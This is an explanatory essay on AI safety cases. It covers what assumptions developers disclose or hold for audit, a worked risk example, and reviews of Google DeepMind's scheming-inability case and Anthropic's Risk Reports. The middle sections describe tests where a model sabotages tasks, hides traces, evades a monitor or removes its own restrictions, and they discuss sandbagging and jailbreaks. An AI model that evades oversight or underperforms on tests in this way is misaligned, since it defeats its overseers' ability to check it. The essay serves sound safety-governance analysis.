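# Which assumptions an AI developer's safety case must disclose, and which can be held for audit

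## What a safety case assumes, and who can be shown it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways, offshore platforms and, more recently, self-driving cars. A company's board may use one to decide whether to release a product, or a regulator may use one to decide whether to license a plant. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Several industries that adopted it later had previously assured safety by showing that a design followed the rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that following rules made people think hard about how their own systems could fail.

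Safety cases came late to AI. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have few settled design rules to follow, and several have shown interest in safety cases since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them part of its research agenda.

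Every safety case relies on some statements that it does not prove, for example that next year's attackers will resemble this year's, or that a test drew out everything the model can do. These statements are its assumptions. A key assumption is one whose failure, within its plausible range, would change the conclusion or the decision. The file behind a safety case can be very long, and few board members or citizens will read all of it. Somebody therefore has to choose which assumptions go into the main disclosure, the document people rely on, and which stay in the files for an auditor to examine.

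### The four parts, and where the assumptions go

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts, and much of the later work on AI uses its description. The objective states what "safe enough" means. In the paper's sketch of a case for an imaginary model, the developer has to show that the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people or more is below 1 in 10 million. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective if all of them are true. The evidence supports the lowest claims and may be test results, forecasts, expert judgement or records of how the company works. The scope is the range of conditions in which the safety case holds.

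Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly otherwise, and they insist that the argument address outcomes. A developer that says it has run all the best available tests has described its process, but it must still give readers a reason to believe that the system is safe enough.

Their imaginary developer makes an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer picks a set of dangerous capabilities, draws a red line for each and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them. A developer could instead claim that safeguards keep a capable model from doing harm (control), that the model reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have vouched for it (deference). The choice of argument largely determines what the developer has to assume. An inability argument assumes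 that the tests drew out the model's full ability, while a control argument assumes that the safeguards will hold up against people trying to get past them.

Buhl and colleagues list assumptions under scope, along with the case's expiry date and the uses it excludes, but their summary of the four parts asks for a clear statement of assumptions under evidence. Two of their examples of scope differ in a way that matters for disclosure. "Valid for two years" is a time limit, and anyone can see when the system has passed it. The other example, that a safeguard resists jailbreaking (the use of crafted prompts to get a model past its refusals), is a factual assumption that may already be false on the day of release without the developer knowing. Readers who are given only the time limit know when to stop trusting the case, but they also need to be given the jailbreaking assumption if they are to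 test it.

### How engineers mark an assumption

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, and a common convention for this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. In the third version of the standard, published by the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club in May 2021, claims are rectangles called goals, the reasoning steps between them are parallelograms, and references to evidence are circles. Arrows with hollow heads connect assumptions, justifications and context to the argument. An assumption is an oval marked with the letter A and contains an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A justification is an oval marked with the letter J and explains why a claim or step is acceptable, for instance because an industry standard permits it. Context has its own shape and gives information readers need to interpret the claim,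 such as the list of hazards the engineers have identified.

In SCSC's example of an assumption, the author argues that a system is safe because the engineers have eliminated every hazard. An oval beside that step contains a large assumption, that all credible hazards have been identified. Nothing else in the diagram accounts for a hazard that nobody thought of.

The symbols also differ in how much of the argument they cover. Under version 2 of SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018), an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the goal or step where the author put it, so the author doesn't need to repeat it lower down. Context works the same way and limits what the claims cover, while a justification applies only to the element beside it. This keeps a diagram tidy, but an author who drops an assumption's oval from a published summary may remove the only record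 of it, although every claim below still depends on it.

The main difference between an assumption and an ordinary claim is that the author has chosen not to argue for the assumption. When SCSC translates GSN into a common data model for assurance cases, an assumption becomes a claim labelled "assumed". Adelard, which supplies software for drawing assurance-case diagrams, says an author can state an assumption explicitly either because they are uncertain about it or because another party has to address it. An assumption of the second kind does little good if the other party never sees it. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence adds that each assumption should be a single unambiguous statement that is either true or false. "The safeguards are robust" is too vague to meet this rule, but an author could instead write "the safeguards miss no more than 1% of serious attempts".

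A statement worded this way gives a critic something specific to challenge. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and a published jailbreak that works one time in five would be a defeater for the 1% figure. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, Gallina and colleagues, 2025), a machine-readable version of the GSN standard, lets a defeater challenge any element of the diagram, including assumptions. It also keeps the standard's "public" mark, which an author uses to make an assumption visible to the people who write the other modules of the argument. So even within one organisation, someone decides which assumptions are shared between modules.

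### The full case and the safety case report

UK Ministry of Defence guidance, quoting the ministry's own defence standard, distinguishes a safety case from a safety case report. The safety case is the argument together with all its evidence. The report is a document that "summarises the arguments and evidence of the Safety Case" and records progress against the safety programme. The ministry treats the report as a snapshot on the date of publication that gives limited assurance and highlights where the argument is weak.

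Writers on AI have distinguished less carefully between a safety case and a report of one. Buhl and colleagues call safety cases "reports" in their abstract, but later describe a living document that the developer maintains for as long as the system exists. The distinction matters because when an assumption is missing from a report, an outside reader cannot tell whether the developer recorded it in the full case and judged it minor, or never noticed it.

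### Five levels of disclosure

Once the developer has written down an assumption, it can make that assumption available at five levels. In the table below, "integrator" means a company that builds its own product on the system.

| Level | Who can read the assumption | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Anyone | Test it, dispute it, compare it with later events |
| Filed with a regulator | Officials | Ask questions, and refuse or restrict approval where the law gives them that power |
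| Passed to users or integrators | Those who run the system or build on it | Stay within it, or find out in time that they cannot |
| Opened to a reviewer | Chosen outsiders, usually under an agreement | Check it against the evidence and report what they found |
| Kept on file | The developer's staff, and anyone with a right to demand it | Reconstruct later what the developer believed and when |

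Disclosure at one of these levels does not necessarily include or replace disclosure at another. An integrator may receive operating limits that no regulator has asked for, and publication does not make review unnecessary, since outsiders have also reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind published. The main disclosure depends on who is deciding. It is the filing when a regulator grants the licence, but only publication is enough when the public would otherwise have to take the developer's word.

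An assumption is "held for audit" if the developer has left it out of the main disclosure but has recorded it, has kept the record, and must show it to an authorised reviewer. Even a well-kept file does not qualify if nobody outside the company has a right to see it.

Buhl and colleagues say developers should share their safety cases primarily with governments, and consider giving versions, redacted if necessary, to companies that build on the model, research organisations and the public. A redaction removes a passage from the published version, but the developer keeps the full text. They say an outside reviewer might repeat a single test, check one risk analysis in their field, or read the entire case.

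### Reasons for withholding, and what they cost

Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to contain proprietary and sensitive information, and warn that they may be long and technical. Of the reasons to withhold parts of a safety case, security is the hardest to dismiss. A developer that publishes how its misuse filter fails, and against which techniques, tells attackers how to get past it. But withholding those details also keeps them from outsiders who could show that a claimed 1% miss rate is really 10%. The developer can partly resolve this conflict by publishing the rate and how it was measured, and showing the successful prompts only to a reviewer.

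Withholding trade secrets often disadvantages customers. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for some further training after release, up to a stated share of the computation used for the original model. Training beyond that allowance requires a new safety case. If the developer keeps the original amount of computation secret, a customer that trains the model further cannot tell whether it has exceeded the allowance, and so cannot know whether the safety case still covers its product. The developer could solve this without publishing the figure by giving it to customers in confidence.

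Privacy comes up less often. The evidence in the same sketch includes the names of experts who helped set the red lines, and some experts may not want their names on a document about weapons. Records of users' conversations are even more sensitive. But a reader who can't see the experts' names can't judge whether they knew the subject or had a stake in the answer, and must rely on a reviewer who has seen the list.

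Length is also a problem, and publishing everything does not solve it, as the paperwork that swelled the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft showed. But when a safety case is shortened, the developer chooses what to leave out. Length is a good reason to omit forty pages of test results, but a poor reason to omit the assumption that the tests drew out the model's full ability, since an assumption usually fits in a sentence.

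When a regulator can read a safety case but the public cannot, the public also can't see how the regulator reviewed it. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions, or submit to audits themselves. These measures let people judge whether someone competent asked about the developer's assumptions, even though they don't reveal what those assumptions were.

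### A worked example: three assumptions and one claim

The numbers here are illustrative and describe no actual developer. Suppose a developer claims that catastrophic misuse of its model is rarer than 1 in 10,000 per year, that is, that the yearly risk is below 0.0001. It assumes that there will be 2 serious attempts a year, that its safeguards will miss 1% of them, and that each miss has a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The estimate is the product of the three:

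2 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00002

Strictly speaking, this is the expected number of catastrophes per year, but for numbers this small it is almost equal to the probability of a catastrophe in a year. The estimate is a fifth of the limit, so the claim seems to hold with a comfortable margin.

All the inputs are uncertain. Suppose there could plausibly be as many as 5 attempts a year, each miss could have a 0.3% chance of leading to catastrophe, and the miss rate could be as high as 20% if somebody finds a good jailbreak.

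| Assumption at its upper end | Attempts per year | Missed by safeguards | Catastrophe per miss | Yearly risk | Claim holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00002 | Yes |
| Attempts | 5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00005 | Yes |
| Chance of catastrophe | 2 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.00006 | Yes |
| Miss rate | 2 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.0004 | No |
| Attempts and chance of catastrophe | 5 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.00015 | No |

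The claim fails if the two assumptions other than the miss rate are both at their upper ends, even if the miss rate stays at the 1% the developer stated. A developer that varies one assumption at a time will not find this. It will conclude that only the miss rate is key, put it in the main disclosure, and leave the other two in the files. A reader of the main disclosure could then see the miss rate hold at 1% and not know that the claim had failed.

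The estimate can grow fivefold before it reaches the limit. More attempts would multiply it by 2.5, and a higher chance of catastrophe would multiply it by 3. Each factor is below 5, but their product is 7.5. The developer therefore has to test assumptions in sets. If the plausible errors in a set would together push the estimate past the limit, every assumption in that set is key, even if none would be on its own. With three assumptions, this takes a few minutes. A real case may have dozens and no formula connecting them, so the developer has to judge which ones could plausibly fail together.

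The decision to leave both numbers out of the main disclosure depends on the assumption that they are unrelated. A developer might argue that both are unlikely to be at their upper ends at once. If each has a 1 in 20 chance and the two are unrelated, this happens only 1 time in 400. But they may well be related, since a war could bring both more attempts and more capable people making them.

The multiplication also depends on a fourth, unlisted assumption, that people who get past the safeguards are no more dangerous than people who do not. Suppose that one attempt in ten comes from an expert, that the safeguards miss 10% of the experts' attempts and nobody else's, and that an expert who gets through causes a catastrophe 1% of the time. The overall miss rate is still 1%. If the developer took its 0.1% from attackers in general, most of whom are harmless amateurs, it will still calculate 0.00002.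 The true figure is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0002, which is twice the limit. Sorting the listed assumptions into published and unpublished, however carefully, would not have revealed this one. Somebody has to check the calculation itself, which is a reason to publish it, or at least show it to a reviewer, along with the inputs.

### The objection from established practice

Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on AI uses the term "safety case" but omits a good deal of the practice. The work they criticize includes the paper by Buhl and colleagues, an earlier one by Joshua Clymer and co-authors, and the templates that researchers at the AI Security Institute later built on Clymer's framework.

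Feakins and colleagues object mainly to how late AI developers start their safety cases. In established practice, work on the case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly start once the model exists, and they argue essentially that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Testing for bird strikes is one step among many, and an aircraft's not crashing in tests would not be enough to call it safe.

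This complaint is only partly justified against Buhl and colleagues. They tell developers to sketch the argument during development, use the sketch in choosing safeguards, and keep checking claims after release. If the case gives a success rate for a safeguard, the developer should track the actual rate, and a new jailbreak should prompt an update. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this passage but rightly call it brief, and Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example. The complaint applies more strongly to Clymer and co-authors, who chose to focus on deployment decisions.

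The comparison with aircraft is also weak because an aircraft engineer can usually predict what a design change will do, while nobody can yet do that reliably for a frontier model. A developer can filter material about weapons out of the training data early in development, but it has to test the finished model to find out how much less dangerous the model has become. Safety cases will therefore rely more on tests in AI than in aviation, at least for now. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to be hard to apply to frontier AI. Their worked argument covers two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developer's aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is an illustration based on evidence from published research, and does not show that anyone can complete such a case for a real model.

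Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI researchers diagram their arguments. In one template, a claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The objection seems right for the template's notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence. It does not apply to GSN, in which SCSC allows evidence to support a claim directly, as Feakins and colleagues do in their own GSN diagram. In either notation, though, the step from "the model failed our hacking tests" to "the model poses no risk" assumes that the tests drew out all that the model could do, and a safety case that omits the step also leaves that assumption unstated.

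Feakins and colleagues have a weaker argument against risk cases, which argue that a system is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could commission a risk case from a third party as a check on confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it, and that its inventors meant risk cases to replace safety cases. That history is weak evidence against using the two together. SCSC, which belongs to the established safety-case tradition, particularly recommends that authors and reviewers look for counter-arguments while they evaluate a case.

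AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the method's record in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the researchers carry over none of those industries' techniques, and that what remains may be "paper safety", documents that confirm a decision somebody has already made. This is a serious warning, but that record isn't the only justification. Buhl and colleagues also argue that writing out the reasoning exposes gaps in it, which would be useful even if no other industry had tried it. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

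If AI developers accepted the criticism and wrote safety cases that covered a model's whole life, they would have more assumptions to disclose. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer cannot remove every trace of weapons-related material from its training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, finds that this works imperfectly, and adds a further safeguard. Some risk remains, and a named person accepts it. This residual risk rests on assumptions about the data, the training method and the success of each step. Developers are also most likely to call these details trade secrets, so the public could well see a smaller share of a safety case that met the York standard.

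## Google DeepMind's published case and its outside review

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues). In April 2026 an outside team published a detailed review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues). The reviewers worked almost entirely from published documents, so their difficulties are a fair guide to which assumptions a reader could find in those documents.

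The case is an inability argument, like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched for their imaginary model. Google DeepMind supposes that the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. It then argues that the model still could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing those goals covertly. Google DeepMind therefore does not have to prove that the model's goals are good, which would be harder.

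### The argument and the tests

Google DeepMind's argument is about two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion. Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant details of one's own deployment, such as which files restrict what one can do, and to use them. In the first branch of the argument, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. If H stands for "could cause severe harm", S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is:

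H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore, not H

The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the first two lines. Google DeepMind offers evidence that the model lacks both abilities, although the conclusion would follow if it lacked just one.

The first line rests largely on a comparison with employees. Google DeepMind reasons that a company's ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, and that a model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. The harms it considers are sabotage of code, research and decisions.

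For the second line, Google DeepMind ran 16 tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model has to do something underhand without an overseer noticing, and the testers compare its score with people's scores. In one, it must subvert a task and then remove the traces, and in another it must phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor misses it. In most of the awareness tests, the model must notice and remove a restriction in a configuration file to finish its task. For instance, it may have to switch off a filter for swear words before it can write an angry email.

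Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on awareness. It had 50 attempts at each of the eleven tests and never solved eight of them. Its best result was a 42% success rate at giving itself access to more tools. On stealth, it had low success rates on three of the five tests, but it succeeded about 44% of the time at sabotaging decisions and about 35% of the time on a test called oversight pattern, which was similar to how people did. The argument only requires the model to lack one of these abilities, so the poor awareness scores could be enough to support it, provided that the awareness tests measured the right thing.

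### Assumptions and admitted doubts

The two branches rest on at least six assumptions. Google DeepMind raised doubts about most of them itself, and the reviewers added more.

| Assumption | Doubt raised by Google DeepMind | What the reviewers added |
|---|---|---|
| Employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | None on the reviewers' list | Large accidents contradict it |
| The company will oversee AI at least as closely as employees | Cost, or the sheer volume of AI-written code, may weaken oversight | The paper does not specify who reviews the model's work, or how fast they can step in |
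| AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight | AI may act faster, have more chances to cause harm, or have superhuman skills that make stealth unnecessary | Many copies of one model may fail in the same way |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | Researchers disagree about the level required | Prompts, memory and leaked credentials can supply what the model would otherwise have to work out |
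| The tests resemble real sabotage | They may be too hard or too specific | They mainly examine the model without the tools and memory it would have in use |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | Better supporting software, awareness of being in a test, or deliberate underperformance may hide ability | Google DeepMind took no measures against deliberate underperformance |

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and credit 10 of them to Google DeepMind. They call the case unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses compared with most public justifications for frontier models. But Google DeepMind called its own doubts important and still maintained that the case would hold for the near future. It did not estimate the risk those doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable. Readers who learn of a doubt know what to examine, but they also need to know how much the developer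 thinks it matters.

### How the review worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Some of them had never worked on a safety case before. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. METR, a research organisation, had much more contact with Anthropic when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

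The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, and John Rushby set out in 2021. It aims at "indefeasible confidence", meaning no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Authors must justify each step from one claim to the next in a separate statement called a side-warrant, and explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. They must also look for defeaters and either answer each one or assess the residual risk and have somebody accept it. Side-warrants help reveal hidden assumptions, because an author who has to write down why a step works will often notice what it takes for granted.

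The reviewers first read the paper separately, to avoid groupthink. They then checked the logic claim by claim, drew their own model of the system, worked out how harm could occur and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. Much of this work went into reconstructing things that Google DeepMind may already have had. Barrett and colleagues say that in a closer exchange with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

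### Scope that the reader has to guess

The top claim in the published diagram is that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. X and Y are placeholders that the paper only partly fills in.

Google DeepMind's published case never defines severe harm. In another paper, Google DeepMind had declined to set a threshold, saying that society should decide. The reviewers therefore had to set their own, which was a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

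The paper also lacks a model of the system, so the reviewers could not tell whether the claim covers only the language model or also its memory, its tools and the software that lets it act. They drew a system of eleven components and concluded that the tests examined only one, the language model. That conclusion is a little harsh, since by the reviewers' own description the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer. However, that set-up is still far simpler than a working deployment with long-term memory and access to company systems.

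"Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. The paper does not say which teams would use the model or what they would use it for.

Google DeepMind extends its safety case to the model's "immediate successors" within four months but gives no measurable condition that would end the case sooner. The case relies on the model lacking planning and situational awareness, but the company has good reason to improve both because they make a model more useful.

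The hazard analysis is a prose description of the three sabotage threats. The reviewers found no hazard log (a register of what could go wrong, with causes and severity), no target for acceptable risk and no estimate of the remaining risk. They added that such documents may exist inside the company.

An engineer would normally record most of these matters as context. But when a developer leaves the scope out, readers have to assume one, and their verdict depends on what they assume. The claim is fairly easy to believe if a few hundred researchers use the model on isolated machines and "severe harm" means a threat to humanity. The same test scores support the same claim far less well if 185,000 people can use the model on software that billions of others run, and severe harm begins at $1 billion. An undisclosed scope is therefore itself an assumption, and here a key one. Google DeepMind might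 have good reasons not to disclose exactly which systems the model can reach, but it is hard to think of a security reason for not defining severe harm.

### Whether employees can cause severe harm

Google DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cites "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short passage about how oversight of employees has worked in the past, which they call an intuitive analogy.

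The reviewers then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, although the estimate they cite was for up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. In each case, a single change reached an important system and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

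These examples have two weaknesses. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers define as the threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, while the safety case is about a model that causes harm deliberately. A scheming model would have to get a harmful change past the checks, and would probably need some skill at making it look innocent, though much less than top human-level stealth. If the change could pass for an ordinary mistake, the model might have little to hide. So the premise is false as the diagram words it, and doubtful in the narrower form that the argument needs.

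The reviewers could raise this objection only because Google DeepMind had published the premise. The premise is one line in a diagram, and publishing it gave attackers nothing useful.

They also object that the argument's second line only requires showing that the model lacks one of the two abilities. They argue that a model with stealth but no awareness could still cause harm if somebody put the relevant information in its prompt, and that a model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. They want the developer to show that the model lacks both. Strictly speaking, this is an objection to the first line, because if severe harm did require both abilities, showing that the model lacked one would be enough.

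### How much the tests support

The reviewers judged the evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test results if a claim is true divided by their probability if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time, and that a model with it still fails 60% of the time because it plans badly or gives up early. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6. A reader who thought it 50% likely that the model lacked awareness should raise that to only about 61% after seeing a failure.

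Barrett and colleagues graded the evidence in words rather than giving such numbers, because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They found moderate confirmation for the narrow claims that, in these tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth or the particular kind of awareness measured. They found only weak confirmation for the claims the safety case needs, which are that the model lacks these abilities in deployment.

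One reason is that there were fewer independent tests than it appeared. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file problem, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Most of the tests also ran in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over weeks of use. Of the five stealth tests, only the ones on covering tracks and evading a monitor gave meaningful support.

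Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a harder problem. To sandbag, a model has to recognise that it is being tested, which takes some situational awareness. Taking the low scores at face value therefore assumes part of what they are supposed to establish.

The grades are the judgement of two members of the team, who found the exercise valuable but its results not directly useful. The overlap between the tests is easier to verify because Google DeepMind released them. If it had published only the scores, readers would have seen eleven results on awareness and had no way to know that nine of the tests were nearly the same.

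### Whether anyone relied on the case

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it only as research. They still judged it by the standard for a case that supports a deployment decision, which an exploratory paper will nearly always fail to meet. They also say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind.

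A good deal of evidence suggests that the published case was research. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March 2025 without a published safety report (Fortune, 2025), and the paper followed in May. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and illustrative, and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. That same month, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it reviews safety cases before an external launch when a model reaches a relevant capability threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none.

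The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, and the company has kept using its premise. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) repeats that a model needs basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth to cause severe harm by sabotage. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, although the text mentions five stealth tests, and concludes that the model had not reached the misalignment thresholds. Again the company gives no acceptance criteria, because research on the approach is at an early stage. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it dates to 17 April 2026, has a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, such levels concern harm that is significant but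 not severe, and reaching one triggers a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards.

The standard the reviewers chose was therefore severe for a paper published in May 2025, but it is a reasonable guide to what the company should disclose now. An exploratory paper does not need a hazard log. But once a developer repeats the paper's premise in a report on a released model, readers have more at stake and need to know what the premise assumes about oversight.

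### What a customer would need to know

Barrett and Bloomfield returned to the case with other co-authors in August 2026. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes it as arguably a control case, because its argument relies on oversight inside Google. This fits the earlier reviewers' belief that Google DeepMind had made the top claim broad on purpose, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

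Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues imagined a robotics company that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for its products, and tried to build a safety case for it on top of Google DeepMind's. They found the original of little use because its claim covers deployment inside Google, and a company that buys access to the model does not also get Google's oversight. Many customers would also want protection against losses far below $1 billion, a figure that comes from the 2026 review, not from Google DeepMind. They eventually withdrew the assumption that the robotics company's oversight was equivalent to Google's and designed separate controls. The exercise was a trial on paper, and they describe the resulting case as immature.

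They recommend that developers supply "safety application conditions" with their models. These would state the assumptions of use under which the safety claim holds and what the claim requires of whoever builds on the model. On this view, Google's customers need to see an assumption about how closely Google watches its own systems, even though it looks like an internal matter.

### The rule for restricted material

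Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer may have to restrict some information for security or commercial reasons. They say the developer should then state that the restricted evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, give trusted outside reviewers controlled access to it. How much access reviewers need depends on how critical the deployment decision is.

Under this rule, readers would have known whether the missing hazard log existed. Google DeepMind could have written that it keeps a log, that the log supports its choice of three threats, and that reviewers may read it under an agreement. It could not truthfully have written this without a log, so readers would have known from the statement's absence that there was none.

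In Appendix M of the review, the authors list what developers should give to reviewers. The main items are:

- the decision that the case supports, and whether the case is a justification for deployment, a sketch of a method or exploratory research;
- the claims, arguments and evidence, with the exact model version, the deployment context and the operational assumptions;
- known defeaters, the weakest parts of the argument, the evidence that would overturn the conclusion, and the changes that would end the case's validity;
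- the design of each test, including prompts, tools, human baselines, how the developer chose the pass marks, and any measures against sandbagging;
- models of the system and its environment, showing who can use it, what it can reach and who can stop it;
- the hazard log, the routes to harm, the risk targets, and an estimate of the remaining risk with a reason for accepting it;
- access to run tests and inspect transcripts or, failing that, run logs, monitor outputs, near misses and proof that the controls were in place.

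They also want the organisation to sign the case as its author, because the organisation is responsible for the release and named employees may find public criticism uncomfortable.

The appendix's list is for reviewers, who may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and it does not separate what the public should read from what only reviewers should see. Judging by the items, a developer could publish the decision, the scope and most operational assumptions. It could apply the rule on restricted material to the evidence for those assumptions, such as test prompts and monitor outputs, and to any assumption that itself points to a weakness, such as a blind spot in a monitor.

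A weakness of the rule is that the developer decides what to restrict, whom to trust and when access is possible. A developer could acknowledge a file and describe its role, but never trust any reviewer enough to show them the file. Such a file would not count as held for audit, because no regulator or contracted reviewer could insist on seeing it.

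## Anthropic's Risk Reports, their redactions and their reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for when outsiders must see the safety material the company does not publish. Anthropic first issued this voluntary framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026.

Early versions of the policy relied less on argument. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) that the first version set out the safeguards each level of capability would require, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and asks what argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety. The person who led the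 rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. That may be so, but more now depends on the quality of the argument, which Anthropic publishes in documents called Risk Reports.

### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

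For each threat, Anthropic has to explain why it chose to assess it, give the test results and other evidence, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and analyse the remaining risk. It then has to judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, but goes ahead partly because other companies' models would pose risks anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy.

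The required contents of a Risk Report have no separate entry for assumptions. The closest is a catch-all for other considerations "material to our risk analysis", so a report could cover every item on the list without mentioning the assumption that the tests drew out the model's full ability. The policy handles the assumption that safeguards will keep working as described better, because it requires Anthropic either to keep its practices in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report.

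Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 disclosed a gap in the company's safeguards four months after the gap had ended. The report runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and most press coverage was about Anthropic's raising its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported the more serious news that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on chats with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anyone who had assumed that the filters covered all use of the models was wrong for those eleven months. The lag between the report's coverage date and its publication adds to the delay in disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026),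 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

### Who sees which version

Anthropic says it will aim to minimise redactions. It lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for making them, but the list is open-ended. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason, which it warns will often be "very high-level".

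| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The published version, with each redaction disclosed |
| All staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal redactions |
| At least 200 employees | The full text |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report and the internal feedback on it, once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it |
| External reviewers | Everything except what the law, or the protection of Anthropic's legal rights, requires it to withhold, though possibly only some sections each |

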